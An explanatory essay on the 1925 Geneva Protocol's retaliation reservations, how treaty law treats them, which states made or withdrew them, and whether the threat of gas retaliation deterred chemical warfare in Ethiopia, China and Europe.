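# From retaliation reservations under the 1925 Geneva Protocol to the Chemical Weapons Convention's unconditional ban

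## What did the 1925 Geneva Protocol forbid, and what is a reservation?

The Geneva Protocol is a one-page treaty of 17 June 1925 in which states promised one another not to use poison gas or germ weapons in war. It is still in force, with 146 parties on 1 April 2025 according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a centenary chapter by Zanders, a historian of chemical and biological warfare. Many governments joined on the condition that they would keep the promise only towards other parties, and only for as long as the enemy kept it too. This kind of condition is called a reservation. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has no such conditions, and its members gave up the weapons themselves as well as their use. According to Zanders, most of the states with reservations to the Protocol have since withdrawn them.

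### How an export ban became a ban on use

Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, but states did not agree on a general ban until almost seven years after it ended. In 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in Washington that outlawed gas warfare, but it never took effect because France objected to its provisions on submarines and refused to ratify it. States tried again at a conference on the arms trade, which the League of Nations (the forerunner of the United Nations) held in Geneva from 4 May to 17 June 1925. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a longer working paper with the same title as the chapter, follows the negotiation committee by committee. Theodore Burton, the head of the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting gases meant for war, and the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski wanted the same for bacteriological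 weapons. The delegates soon found that an export ban would not work, because the chemicals were everyday industrial goods and countries with large chemical industries could still make gas at home while their neighbours could not buy any. The conference therefore decided to ban use instead. It took the gas article from the Washington treaty, added bacteriological weapons after a long speech by Sosnkowski, and adopted the result as a separate protocol.

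The idea of a right to retaliate came up at the conference itself. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) quotes the Turkish delegate, Colonel Mehmed Tevfik Bey, who argued that once one side had definitely used gas, its opponent should be free to use it too, "if only as a legitimate means of defence". Other delegates worried about states that might never join. Soviet Russia had stayed away, and a Brazilian admiral warned that a powerful country outside the agreement would endanger those inside it. The reservations that governments later wrote dealt with both parties that broke the agreement and states that never joined it.

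### What the text covers

The *Geneva Protocol* (1925) states its ban in one sentence, which relies on the preamble's condemnation of the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids, materials and devices. The parties accept that ban so far as earlier treaties do not already bind them to it, extend it to bacteriological methods of warfare, and agree to be bound "as between themselves". The mention of earlier treaties obscured a disagreement about whether international law already outlawed gas. The conference's Legal Committee had been unable to conclude that it did, while the Swiss delegate, Colonel Lohner, insisted that it did.

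The Protocol prohibited only use. A party could still develop gas, manufacture it, fill shells with it and store them without breaking its word. It also created no inspectors to check compliance. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, the Protocol implicitly excludes civil wars too. The lack of a ban on stockpiles matters most here, because the Protocol let states keep the right to answer gas with gas, and they needed their own gas to use that right.

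The words "as between themselves" make the Protocol a set of promises between pairs of states. Each party owes the duty to every other party, but under the treaty it owes nothing to a non-party (a state that has not joined). Zanders counts 147 parties as of June 2025, which makes 10,731 pairs, and in principle the duty can differ from one pair to the next.

The Protocol's ban was in one respect less conditional than those in earlier treaties. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, adopted at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, forbade projectiles whose sole object was to spread harmful gas. It applied only in a war between its own parties, and it lapsed as soon as a non-party joined either side. *Hague Convention IV* (1907), whose annexed rules forbid poison and poisoned weapons, applied only if every belligerent was a party. If two great powers that were parties went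 to war, and a small non-party then joined one side with a single brigade, either Hague text would free the great powers from the treaty rule even towards each other. The Protocol has no clause of this kind, so the newcomer would be outside it but the two original enemies would still be bound towards each other.

A treaty's depositary is the government or body that keeps its official record. For the Protocol, this is France. States send their papers to Paris, and the French government tells the others who has joined and when.

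States are also bound by customary international law, the rules that arise from general practice accepted as law and apply whether or not a state has signed a treaty. Zanders writes that most governments and legal scholars now regard the Protocol as part of customary law, so that it binds non-parties as well. It is less clear whether the customary rule also bans retaliation. Custom grows out of what states do and accept, so if many states accepted the ban together with a right to retaliate, the customary rule may have begun with the same exception.

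### Answering a breach

Zanders reads the Protocol as a contract that no longer applies once a party breaks it by using the weapons, so another party to the conflict may use them in return. On this reading, the right to retaliate existed from the start, and the reservations only emphasized it.

The general law of treaties is more restrictive. Its main text is the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), which negotiators finished in 1969. The Convention does not formally govern the Protocol, because it covers only treaties that states concluded after it took effect in 1980. Article 4, however, preserves any of the Convention's rules that bind states independently of it, and lawyers routinely use the Convention as a guide to older treaties. Under Article 60, a serious breach does not by itself end a treaty with many parties, but a state that the breach specially affects may invoke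 it as a ground for suspending the treaty between itself and the offender. The state may not suspend provisions that protect "the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character. Whether a ban on gas is such a provision is arguable, so a government that wanted to be sure of its right to reply had good reason to put it in writing.

Retaliation in kind means answering a banned weapon with the same class of weapon, such as gas with gas. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act of war meant to make an enemy stop its own unlawful acts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes reprisals as lawful only in exceptional cases and under very strict conditions. For example, they must end when the enemy's violation ends. The ICRC also sees a trend towards outlawing them. Crimes of War, a reference work on the laws of armed conflict, separates reprisals "in kind", which break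 the same rule as the enemy did or a closely related one, from reprisals that break an unrelated rule. It also warns that the enemy often sees a supposed reprisal as a crime and responds with reprisals of its own.

Responding to a gas attack with gas can therefore be a reprisal, but it does not have to be. If a reservation has released a state from its duty towards an enemy that used gas first, the state does not violate the Protocol by responding with gas. The Protocol does not require it to show that it is trying to make the enemy comply with the law again, or to stop when the enemy stops. This gives the state much more freedom than the law of reprisals does.

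A no-first-use promise is a promise not to use a weapon unless the enemy uses it first. According to NTI, the reservations generally turned the Protocol into a ban on first use among the parties.

### How a reservation works

Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a reservation as a statement that a state makes on its own, when it signs or joins a treaty, to exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. A statement with that aim is a reservation even if the government calls it a "declaration". A reservation must be in writing and reach the other parties, and a state that makes one on signing must confirm it when it ratifies.

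Under Article 19, a state may not make a reservation that the treaty prohibits or one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The Protocol has no clause on reservations, so only the second test could apply. A state that reserved the right to reply with gas still gave up using it first, which was a good part of what the treaty had to offer.

The other parties may accept a reservation or object to it. A party that does not object within twelve months is treated as having accepted it.

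State A joins the Protocol with a reservation that frees it from the ban towards any state that uses gas first. States B and C join without one. Under Article 21, the reservation changes the treaty between A and B equally for both. If B uses gas first, A may respond with gas, and if A uses gas first, B may do the same, even though B made no reservation. Between B and C, the ban still applies as written.

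Objecting would not help B much. If B objects but lets the treaty enter into force between itself and A, the provision does not apply between them to the extent of the reservation, which for a clause like this one is much the same as accepting the reservation. If B refuses to have the treaty in force with A at all, neither owes the other anything under it, and B is worse off than if it had not objected.

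Withdrawing a reservation means giving it up while staying in the treaty. A state may do this in writing at any time, without anyone's consent, including that of the states that accepted the reservation. The withdrawal takes effect in relation to each other party when that party receives notice. For the Protocol, the state writes to the French government in Paris, which notifies the other parties.

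Withdrawing a reservation adds to a state's obligations, whereas leaving the treaty reduces them. Leaving is also harder, because the Protocol has no exit clause and Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out leaving such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The Vienna Convention also defines a reservation as a statement made when a state joins a treaty, so a government that has withdrawn one ordinarily cannot restore it.

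Suppose A and B made the same reservation, and only A withdraws it. Under Article 21, B's reservation still changes the duty between them for both states, so as far as the Protocol goes, A could still answer gas from B with gas. The exception disappears between two states only when both have withdrawn their reservations, and even then the contract reading would leave a right to reply to a breach. Withdrawals alone therefore could not make the ban on gas unconditional. That took two separate treaties, in which each party commits itself whatever the others do. Zanders points to the phrase "never under any circumstances", which both treaties contain.

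### The main dates

- 17 June 1925: delegates in Geneva sign the Protocol, which enters into general force on 8 February 1928.
- 10 April 1972: the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, opens for signature. It enters into force on 26 March 1975.
- 13 January 1993: the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires their destruction, opens for signature in Paris.
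- 27 April 1997: the Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force.

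## Which states reserved a right to retaliate, and what did their reservations allow?

France was the first state to ratify the Protocol, on 10 May 1926, and most later reservations resemble the one it made then. *Protocol nopens de chemische en bacteriologische oorlog* (1955), published in the Tractatenblad, the official Dutch treaty series, reproduces France's reservation and those that other governments sent to Paris.

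The French reservation has two clauses. The first, a parties-only clause, bound France only towards states that had ratified the Protocol or acceded to it (joined without having signed it). The second, a release clause, would end France's obligations towards any enemy state whose armed forces or allies did not respect the prohibitions.

The parties-only clause added little, because the Protocol already bound its parties only "as between themselves". When France ratified, no other state had done so, so France owed the duty to nobody. The clause was probably a precaution. The preamble states the goal of a ban that everyone accepts as international law, so a government that wanted to remain free to use the banned weapons against non-parties had reason to say so explicitly.

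France's release clause worked "de plein droit", meaning automatically, so France did not have to give notice or wait for anyone else to establish that an attack had taken place. An enemy that had never used gas could lose its protection if its ally had used gas, even against a country other than France. The clause also set no limit on how much gas France could use in reply, or for how long. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide to the negotiations from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes such reservations as permitting proportionate retaliation in kind, but the French text does not mention proportion.

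France's reservation allowed more than retaliation in kind. The whole Protocol ceased to apply towards an enemy that violated it, including the ban on germ weapons, so a gas attack would have freed France to reply with bacteria.

### How the other reservations differed

Belgium, Portugal, Estonia, Bulgaria and Chile adopted the French text unchanged, and Britain's wording was very close to it. When Lord Onslow signed for the British Empire in 1925, he declared that his signature did not bind India or any dominion with its own seat in the League of Nations. India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and the Irish Free State therefore joined separately, each with a reservation containing both clauses. Canada, Romania and the Soviet Union extended the release clause to an enemy's allies "in fact", so the use of gas by an informal ally would also trigger it.

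A few states departed further from the model.

| State and year | To whom it owed the duty | What released it | Weapons it could then use under the Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1926 | Parties only | A breach by an enemy or an enemy's ally | Gas and germ weapons |
| Spain, 1929 | States that accept and observe the same duty | The other state ceasing to observe it | Gas and germ weapons |
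| Netherlands, 1930 | No added limit | A breach by an enemy or an enemy's ally | Gas only |
| Czechoslovakia, 1938 | No added limit | A breach by any state or its ally | Gas and germ weapons |
| People's Republic of China, 1952 | No added limit | A failure by other parties to observe the Protocol | Gas and germ weapons |
| United States, 1975 | No added limit | A breach by an enemy or an enemy's ally | Gas only |

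The act of 31 July 1930 by which the Dutch parliament approved the Protocol also required the government to make the reservation. Any breach by an enemy would release the Netherlands from the ban on "chemical warfare" only, so if an enemy had attacked with germs, the Dutch could have answered with gas but not with germs. Britain moved towards the same position in 1933. According to Bernauer, the draft disarmament treaty it put before the League that year allowed retaliation with chemical weapons, banned germ weapons unconditionally, and protected non-parties as well. The League's disarmament conference broke up without adopting it.

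China's condition is the loosest of the group. The nationalist government had joined in 1929 without a reservation. In July 1952 Zhou Enlai, the foreign minister of the People's Republic, recognised that accession and promised to carry out the Protocol strictly, "provided that all the other contracting and acceding Powers observe them reciprocally". Read literally, this condition could free China from its obligations to every party if any one of them breached the Protocol. The word "reciprocally" better fits a narrower reading, in which China is freed only from its obligations to the offender. Zhou did not call his condition a reservation, but the name makes no difference under the Vienna Convention's definition.

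Israel joined in February 1969, and BNB Legal's *Protocol For The Prohibition of The Use In War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*, a legal website's treaty summary, lists it among the states with reservations. Syria, Jordan, Kuwait and Libya declared that joining the Protocol did not mean recognising Israel or entering into treaty relations with it. Syria declared only this, while the other three also reserved a right to respond to a breach. Because the Protocol consists of promises between pairs of states, Syria's refusal of treaty relations, if effective, would mean that it and Israel owed each other nothing under the Protocol, even before an attack.

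### How many states made reservations?

When the Second World War began, 42 states had joined the Protocol, and Tractatenblad lists reservations for 19 of them. Sixteen had both clauses, the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia had only a release clause, and Spain had only a reciprocity condition. The true number may be 20, because Serbia's parliament voted in 2009 to withdraw a reservation inherited from Yugoslavia, and Tractatenblad lists no Yugoslav reservation.

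The other 23 states, including Germany, Italy, Poland, Turkey, Sweden, Ethiopia and Iran, made no reservations. Germany had little use for a right to retaliate when it ratified in 1929, because the Treaty of Versailles forbade it to make or import poison gas. Italy was under no such restriction, so military power alone does not explain which states made reservations.

The number of later reservations depends on the counting rule. Here, a state counts once if, on joining, it said it was bound only towards other parties or would be released after a breach, whatever it did afterwards. Statements that concern only the recognition of Israel do not count. *Summary and Analysis*, a history of the Protocol on NTI's website, ends with a list from the early 1990s in which 37 states meet this test. Israel and Ireland also meet it. The list omits Israel, and it shows no reservation for Ireland because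 Ireland had withdrawn its own in February 1972, as the United Nations Treaty Series records in *Withdrawal of reservations made upon accession by Ireland*. That makes 39, close to the "some 40 States" that Bernauer gives for 1990.

Of these 39 states, 28 made their reservations themselves. Nineteen did so before the war and nine later: China, Mongolia, Nigeria, Israel, Libya, Kuwait, the United States, Jordan and South Korea.

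The remaining 11 were former colonies or dependencies that inherited a reservation at independence. Nine had been British (the Bahamas, Botswana, Burma, Fiji, Grenada, Guyana, the Seychelles, Singapore and Swaziland), Papua New Guinea inherited Australia's reservation, and Suriname inherited the Dutch one. This part of the count is uncertain because the Dutch government's Treaty Database, in its entry *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, lists only Fiji, Grenada and Papua New Guinea as successors to the Protocol. It lists Swaziland as having joined in its own name in 1991 and does not list the other seven as parties.

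The same database marks 20 more states as successors, including Cyprus, Malta, Pakistan and Ukraine, but the NTI list shows no reservation for any of them. Each had been part of, or ruled by, a state that had one. Under the Vienna Convention on succession to treaties, a newly independent state is presumed to keep its predecessor's reservation unless it indicates otherwise. Barbados indicated that it was dropping Britain's. Most of the others said nothing, so on that presumption the number of inherited reservations would be well above 11.

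The list also contains mistakes. It attributes a statement on Israel to the Netherlands, whose reservation dates from 1930, eighteen years before Israel was founded. It gives Spain and China the same code as France, although their texts differ. It stops at Uruguay, so Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen are missing. The figure of 28 explicit reservations is best treated as a minimum.

Reservations have since gone out of fashion among new members. Honduras joined in 2025 and Andorra in 2026, both without one.

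### Why the United States took fifty years

States rarely gave reasons in the texts of their reservations. The United States is the best-documented case, because its government had to defend its position before the Senate.

The Senate had approved the gas ban in the Washington treaty of 1922 without a dissenting vote. *Summary and Analysis* suggests that this went smoothly because a senator had been in the delegation that negotiated it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended the Geneva Protocol, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied against it so effectively that it never came to a vote. President Roosevelt declared in June 1943 that the opinion of mankind had outlawed these weapons, and his government held that the ban on first use had become customary law, but the United States still did not ratify the Protocol. In 1949 the Senate returned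 it to President Truman along with other old treaties it had never acted on.

The issue returned during the Vietnam War, when American forces used tear gas and herbicides on a large scale. In 1966 Hungary accused the United States at the United Nations of violating the Protocol's rules. The United States replied that the Protocol did not cover non-toxic gases or herbicides. Most governments disagreed. In 1969 the General Assembly adopted, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, a resolution that treated the use of all chemical and biological agents in war as contrary to international law. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it.

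On 25 November 1969, while that debate was going on, President Nixon announced that he would send the Protocol back to the Senate. He reaffirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons and extended the promise to incapacitating ones, which disable people temporarily. He gave up germ weapons altogether. Bernauer points out that this policy went further than the Protocol because it applied towards every country. The policy was also hard to reconcile with a parties-only clause, and the American reservation does not have one.

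In August 1970, Secretary of State William Rogers said the United States would join the Protocol on the understanding that it did not ban tear gas or herbicides. The United States would also keep the right to retaliate with chemical weapons if an enemy used them first, but it would not keep such a right for germ weapons. This distinction followed military opinion at the time. Armies had used gas repeatedly, whereas the effects of germ weapons seemed too unpredictable to be much use in battle. The United States therefore gave up little by promising unconditionally not to use germ weapons, and it was already destroying its stocks of them.

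Ratification was held up by a dispute over tear gas and herbicides, not by the right to retaliate. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, objected to the "restrictive understandings" on these chemicals and preferred no ratification to ratification on those terms. Supporters of exempting the chemicals argued that police forces and farmers used them every day, and that tear gas could save lives in battle. Opponents replied that armies often used tear gas to drive people into the open and then shot them, and that a war that began with irritants could escalate to lethal gas. The committee did not act on the Protocol for four years, and it held up the Biological Weapons Convention as well.

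The Ford administration and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reached a compromise in 1974. The committee agreed not to contradict the government's view that the Protocol did not cover herbicides or riot-control agents. In return, the government promised to renounce the first use of both in war as a matter of national policy, with exceptions such as clearing vegetation around bases and rescuing downed pilots. Senators asked what would stop a later president from widening the exceptions. Fred Iklé, the director of the government's arms control agency, admitted that nothing in law would, but thought such a change "extremely unlikely to happen" because the Senate's consent had depended on the policy.

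The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously on 16 December 1974. President Ford ratified it on 22 January 1975, and the United States deposited its ratification in Paris on 10 April, nearly fifty years after signing the Protocol. Its reservation, like the Dutch one, releases it only from the ban on gas, and only towards an enemy that breaks the Protocol or has an ally that does.

### Who may use gas on whom?

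The Protocol forbids its parties to use gas on each other, but it does not protect non-parties from parties, or parties from non-parties. This is true whether or not a party has a parties-only clause like the one in France's reservation. Any protection for non-parties has to come from customary law. Bernauer saw a clear tendency by 1990 to treat the ban as covering non-parties, even though the reserving states had not withdrawn their parties-only clauses.

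The table shows what changes after a first attack, assuming Article 21 of the Vienna Convention lets B rely on A's reservation to the same extent as A.

| First attack | Who may reply with gas under the Protocol |
|---|---|
| B attacks A | A may use gas on B |
| A attacks B | B may use gas on A, although B made no reservation |
| N attacks A; B is N's ally in the war | A may use gas on N and also on B |
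| N attacks B; A is N's ally in the war | B may use gas on N and also on A |
| N attacks A, and B is not in the war | A may use gas on N, but not on B |

The third and fourth rows show the harshest results. A party that has complied with the Protocol can lawfully be attacked with gas because of something its ally did, even if the ally never joined the Protocol. If A had joined without a reservation, A and B would still be bound not to use gas against each other in both cases, whatever N did.

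The reservations do not make clear whether B, having attacked A with gas, may use it again after A has replied in kind. A release clause takes effect when the enemy does not "respect the prohibitions". If A's reply counts as a failure to respect them, B is released as soon as A responds, and neither side is bound by the prohibition towards the other for the rest of the war. If the reply does not count, because the prohibition no longer applied to A, every further use by B is a new violation. The second reading makes more sense, since the first would reward the state that used gas first. But no court or inspector had the task of deciding, so each government would have chosen for itself.

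### Did the reservations change anything?

The reservations changed very little if Zanders is right that the Protocol is a contract that lapses when breached. Bernauer argues that the reservations permit the states that made them to retaliate, and that they led most governments to regard the Protocol as a ban on first use only. If so, Germany, Italy and Iran, which made no reservation, had accepted a ban with no exception for retaliation. NTI attributes the Protocol's no-first-use character to both the reservations and its contractual nature.

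The Dutch and American reservations are hard to reconcile with Zanders's view. Both release the state from the ban on gas but not from the ban on germs. If a breach ended the whole contract anyway, a state attacked with germs could reply with germs, and limiting the reservation to chemical weapons would have no effect. *Summary and Analysis* describes the two states as bound never to use biological weapons against a party, which is correct only if the Protocol survives a breach. Zanders could answer that the two governments were giving up part of a right they would otherwise have had. But states make reservations to reduce their duties, so a reservation would be an odd way to add one.

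The clauses on allies also release a state in cases where the contract reading would not. When a non-party uses gas, no party has broken the contract, so on the contract reading the Protocol still binds the parties on opposing sides towards each other. A release clause frees the victim from its obligations towards every enemy party allied with the non-party. This release is automatic, whereas a state relying on the general law of treaties would first have to meet the conditions in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention.

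Zanders's position is stronger in the simplest case, where one party uses gas on another and the victim wants to reply in kind. A victim without a reservation could argue that the contract had lapsed, or that its reply was a lawful reprisal, but a state with a release clause needed neither argument. Italy, which had no reservation, defended its use of gas in Ethiopia as a reprisal, although the illegal acts it complained of did not involve gas and Bernauer considers the argument legally doubtful.

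The disagreement also affects fewer states than the list of non-reserving countries suggests. The 42 parties of 1939 formed 861 pairs, and in only 253 of them had neither state made a reservation. If Article 21 describes the older law correctly, the other 608 pairs, about 70 per cent, had some form of exception for both sides, although fewer than half of the parties had asked for one. There was no exception between Germany and Poland or between Italy and Ethiopia, but there was one between Germany and Britain because of Britain's reservation. Iran had made no reservation, but Iraq joined in 1931 with both clauses, so Iran could rely on Iraq's reservation if Iraq used gas against it.

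## Did the threat of retaliation keep gas out of war?

The main argument for the reservations was that nobody would use gas first if the victim was free to reply with it. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the United States Senate from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1996) argues that this threat kept gas off the battlefields of the Second World War. He gives President Roosevelt most of the credit and counts the episode among the clearest successes of deterrence in history.

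Four wars between 1935 and 1988 can help test whether the threat of retaliation prevented gas attacks. The table separates what the law allowed a state to do after a gas attack from what the state was able to do.

| War | Legal right to reply with gas | Means to reply | Use of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Disputed: both were parties, neither had a reservation | None | Extensive, by Italy |
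| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Full under the Protocol, because Japan was a non-party | Almost none | Extensive, by Japan |
| Germany against Britain, France and the Soviet Union, 1939–45 | Yes, for both sides, through the Allies' reservations | Stocks on both sides, large from about 1942 | Very little |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Yes, through Iraq's reservation | None at first, perhaps some by the end | Extensive, by Iraq |

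The use of gas against a country was linked much more closely to its ability to retaliate in kind than to its legal right to do so. The Protocol left China freer than Ethiopia to retaliate with gas, but this did not protect China, because it had almost none.

### Italy in Ethiopia

Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928, but historians disagree about whether Ethiopia was a party when the war began. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's legal study *CBW and the Law of War* (1973) treats Ethiopia as a non-party, which would mean that the Protocol formally did not apply. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, date Ethiopia's accession to 20 September 1935, and the ICRC's *The cross in the crosshairs* also counts both states as parties. Other lists give 7 October, four days after the Italian invasion. Both dates are earlier than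 Italy's first well-attested use of gas, in December. Italy also defended itself at the League of Nations by arguing about what the Protocol allowed, which suggests that it thought the Protocol applied.

According to *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), the first volume of the same SIPRI study, Italian aircraft began with tear gas in the Takkaze valley and within days moved on to bombs filled with mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. Each bomb contaminated the ground only within 10 or 20 metres, and Ethiopian soldiers learned to keep away from the fragments. From late January 1936, groups of aircraft instead sprayed the gas over areas too wide for people to escape. The Ethiopians had nothing to protect their skin, and many went barefoot. By March, several ambulance units were treating a hundred or more gas cases a day.

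The Ethiopian casualty figures are unreliable. Soviet writers attributed 15,000 of about 50,000 Ethiopian army casualties to gas. Emperor Haile Selassie told the League that mustard gas had killed tens of thousands. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* gives 275,000 Ethiopian deaths from all causes, more than five times the total casualties in the Soviet estimate. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate numbers. They also cite SIPRI to attribute most of the gas casualties to bombs, but SIPRI says casualties rose enormously only after the spraying began.

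Italy first denied using gas, then told a League committee that the Protocol did not forbid gas as a reprisal for other war crimes. It accused the Ethiopians of torturing, beheading and castrating prisoners, killing non-combatants and using expanding bullets. Both armies committed atrocities, as Grip and Hart note, but the dates do not support Italy's explanation. *Force versus law* (1998), an article on the ICRC's conduct during the war, calls the reprisal argument "a pure lie" and traces Mussolini's stated reasons for using gas. On 27 October 1935 he justified it as a last resort to overcome enemy resistance, and on 16 December as a matter of supreme defence. He did not mention the enemy's methods of war until 28 December, six days after the earliest gas attack that Ethiopia listed.

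The League committee rejected the argument too. Portugal's delegate condemned the use of gas in war, whatever the reason. SIPRI's *CBW and the Law of War* concludes from this episode that a state may use gas in reprisal, if at all, only in response to a breach of the ban on gas and germ weapons. On that view, Italy could not have justified using gas even if all its accusations had been true.

Ethiopia won the argument but gained nothing from it. In *Proteste inascoltate*, Carnevale (2023) finds that the great powers opposed Ethiopia's request for an impartial enquiry, and that Britain and France chose to overlook Italy's crimes for political reasons. Both countries saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany at the time. Italy officially admitted using chemical weapons in 1996.

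Gas probably did not decide the war in Ethiopia. SIPRI judged that it shortened the campaign, but that the Italians would eventually have reached Addis Ababa without it. They used it to guard the flanks of their columns, disrupt communications and turn retreats into routs. Most Ethiopian soldiers carried spears and other traditional weapons, so a right to retaliate with gas would have been worthless to them.

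### Japan in China

Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so it owed China no duty under the Protocol, although it was a party to the older Hague treaties.

Japanese forces seem to have used gas routinely. The army's General Staff, not the Emperor, made the decision. American intelligence reported that in October 1937 the army set up a field laboratory in Shanghai to find out how well the Chinese had prepared for gas. They had hardly prepared, and by the spring of 1938 reports of Japanese gas attacks were becoming frequent.

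Much of the gas was irritant. In July 1938, Japanese troops lit 18,000 toxic candles along a nine-kilometre front to cover an infantry assault. Many reports also describe lethal agents. When Chinese forces retook the city of Ichang in October 1941 and advanced into the hills beyond, the Japanese bombed and shelled them with a mixture of mustard gas and lewisite, which both blister the skin. The Chinese had no gas masks and were barefoot or in straw sandals. They reported 1,600 gas casualties, 600 of them fatal, and an American officer investigated the incident at length. In May 1942, according to another account, Japanese soldiers released gas into tunnels where peasants were hiding and killed some 800 of them.

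The wider figures are less certain. China's government claimed 889 gas incidents before 1939, and a Soviet author attributed up to 10 per cent of Chinese losses in several battles to gas, but neither figure covers the whole war.

Japanese officers argued after the war that irritant gas was lawful because it caused neither death nor permanent injury. Japan did not defend its use of gas as a reprisal. The officers denied using anything stronger, but SIPRI considers this very doubtful, given the number and variety of reports against it, and notes that they were facing war crimes trials. The League's Assembly had already declared, in response to China's complaints, that chemical warfare was contrary to international law.

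One report of China using gas itself comes from a Japanese intelligence unit, which described a Chinese bombardment with phosgene shells in September 1938, but the shells may have been captured Japanese stock. The United States made a more serious threat in June 1942, when Roosevelt warned that if Japan continued to use gas against China, the United States would treat it as an attack on itself and retaliate in kind. The attacks did not end at once, as reports of lethal gas continue until November 1943 and a United States Army survey lists incidents as late as May 1945. Any decline after 1942 would be hard to attribute to the warning alone, because the Chinese had almost no protection against gas until after the United States entered the war, and better protection could also have made gas less attractive.

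### Europe, 1939–45

Germany had made no reservation but could rely on those of Britain, France and the Soviet Union. When war broke out, Hitler declared that Germany would observe the Protocol provided its enemies did. This gave Germany the same public position as its enemies.

Germany was also working on the means to retaliate when it ratified the Protocol in 1929. Its army was secretly testing gas in the Soviet Union, and those who knew of the project saw it as a first step towards being able to reply in kind. By the end of the Second World War Germany had about 70,000 tons of chemical agents, although estimates run from 62,000 to 250,000. The United States had about 135,000 tons, Britain about 35,000 and Japan about 7,500.

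Allied leaders made their threats public. In May 1942, after corresponding with Stalin about a possible German gas attack on the Soviet Union, Churchill promised that Britain would respond to such an attack with gas on military targets throughout Germany. Roosevelt issued a general warning to the Axis in June 1943 and promised in the same statement that the United States would not use gas first.

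These warnings cannot explain why Germany had not used gas in Poland, in France or in the first year of the Soviet campaign. The German army had little use for gas in those campaigns because its advances depended on speed. Gas would have contaminated the ground ahead, burdened the supply lines and forced neighbouring units to coordinate closely. The weather could raise the amount of gas needed for a given effect ten- or twentyfold. General Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote that gas "could only have reduced the speed" of the attack on the Soviet Union. Germany also lacked enough protective equipment to begin a gas war in 1939 or 1940.

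Fear of retaliation still played some part in these years, but it rested largely on a mistake. German specialists believed they were at least fifteen years behind their enemies in gas warfare, but SIPRI judges that German forces were probably at least as well trained and equipped for it as the Western Allies. Ochsner recalled that by 1937–38 the responsible authorities had concluded that keeping gas out of any war was vital to Germany, above all because its large cities had so little protection. Until 1941 or 1942, none of the main belligerents had enough gas to use it except as a last resort.

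The evidence for deterrence is much better for the period after Germany went on the defensive. German officers considered using gas on Soviet partisans who hid in caves and tunnels. Ochsner thought it would have worked and saved German lives. He rejected it because it would have given the Allies an excuse to use gas on every front, and perhaps on German cities, when Germany no longer had the air power to retaliate. His account is one man's view after the event, but he wrote it in 1948 for a restricted American military document, not for the public.

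German restraint was not complete. Accounts of the fighting in Crimea in 1942 describe German troops forcing gas or toxic smoke into quarries near Kerch, where thousands of Soviet soldiers and civilians were hiding. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Ochsner's description of a firm decision not to use gas.

From 1943 the question also involved nerve agents, which attack the nervous system and are far deadlier than mustard gas. Germany had them but the Allies did not. Otto Ambros, a chemist at the firm IG Farben, met Hitler in May 1943. In Nuremberg testimony reproduced by PHDN, a French history website, he recalled warning that other countries could soon copy the new gases and make them in much larger quantities. Ambros was a defendant, so he had good reason to present himself as a restraining influence. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)*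 adds that he exaggerated how devastating an Allied counterattack would be. If so, Germany's leaders again overestimated the threat of retaliation.

The threat of retaliation had less effect on people who expected to lose everything. In the autumn of 1944 Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, three senior Nazi politicians, pressed Germany to use gas. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified that he diverted raw materials away from the gas factories and tried to persuade Hitler that starting a gas war was folly when the Allies controlled the air. He also recalled Hitler suggesting at a military conference that gas might stop the Soviet advance, and that the West might accept its use there. Nobody agreed, and Hitler dropped the subject. After the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, Goebbels demanded nerve gas attacks on Britain. Speer, like Ambros, was defending himself at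 Nuremberg when he first gave his account, but the two accounts name the same three advocates of gas.

According to *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, an article on the History channel's website, senior officers pressed Hitler from early in the war to use the nerve agent sarin. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony of Speer and Ambros, who said the pressure came from party politicians.

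Some historians trace Hitler's reluctance to use gas in battle to his experience of it as a soldier in the First World War. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict* describes the explanations for his restraint as speculative. His government murdered more than a million people with gas in the death camps, so he had no general objection to killing people with it. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, gave a more practical reason. According to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*, he said at Nuremberg that the German army relied so heavily on horses that Allied gas would have crippled its transport. This supports the case for deterrence, since the horses would have been at risk only if the Allies retaliated with gas.

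Fear for cities supports the deterrence explanation, though it is sometimes listed as a rival. A government that withheld gas because it expected the enemy to gas its cities in return was responding to the threat of retaliation.

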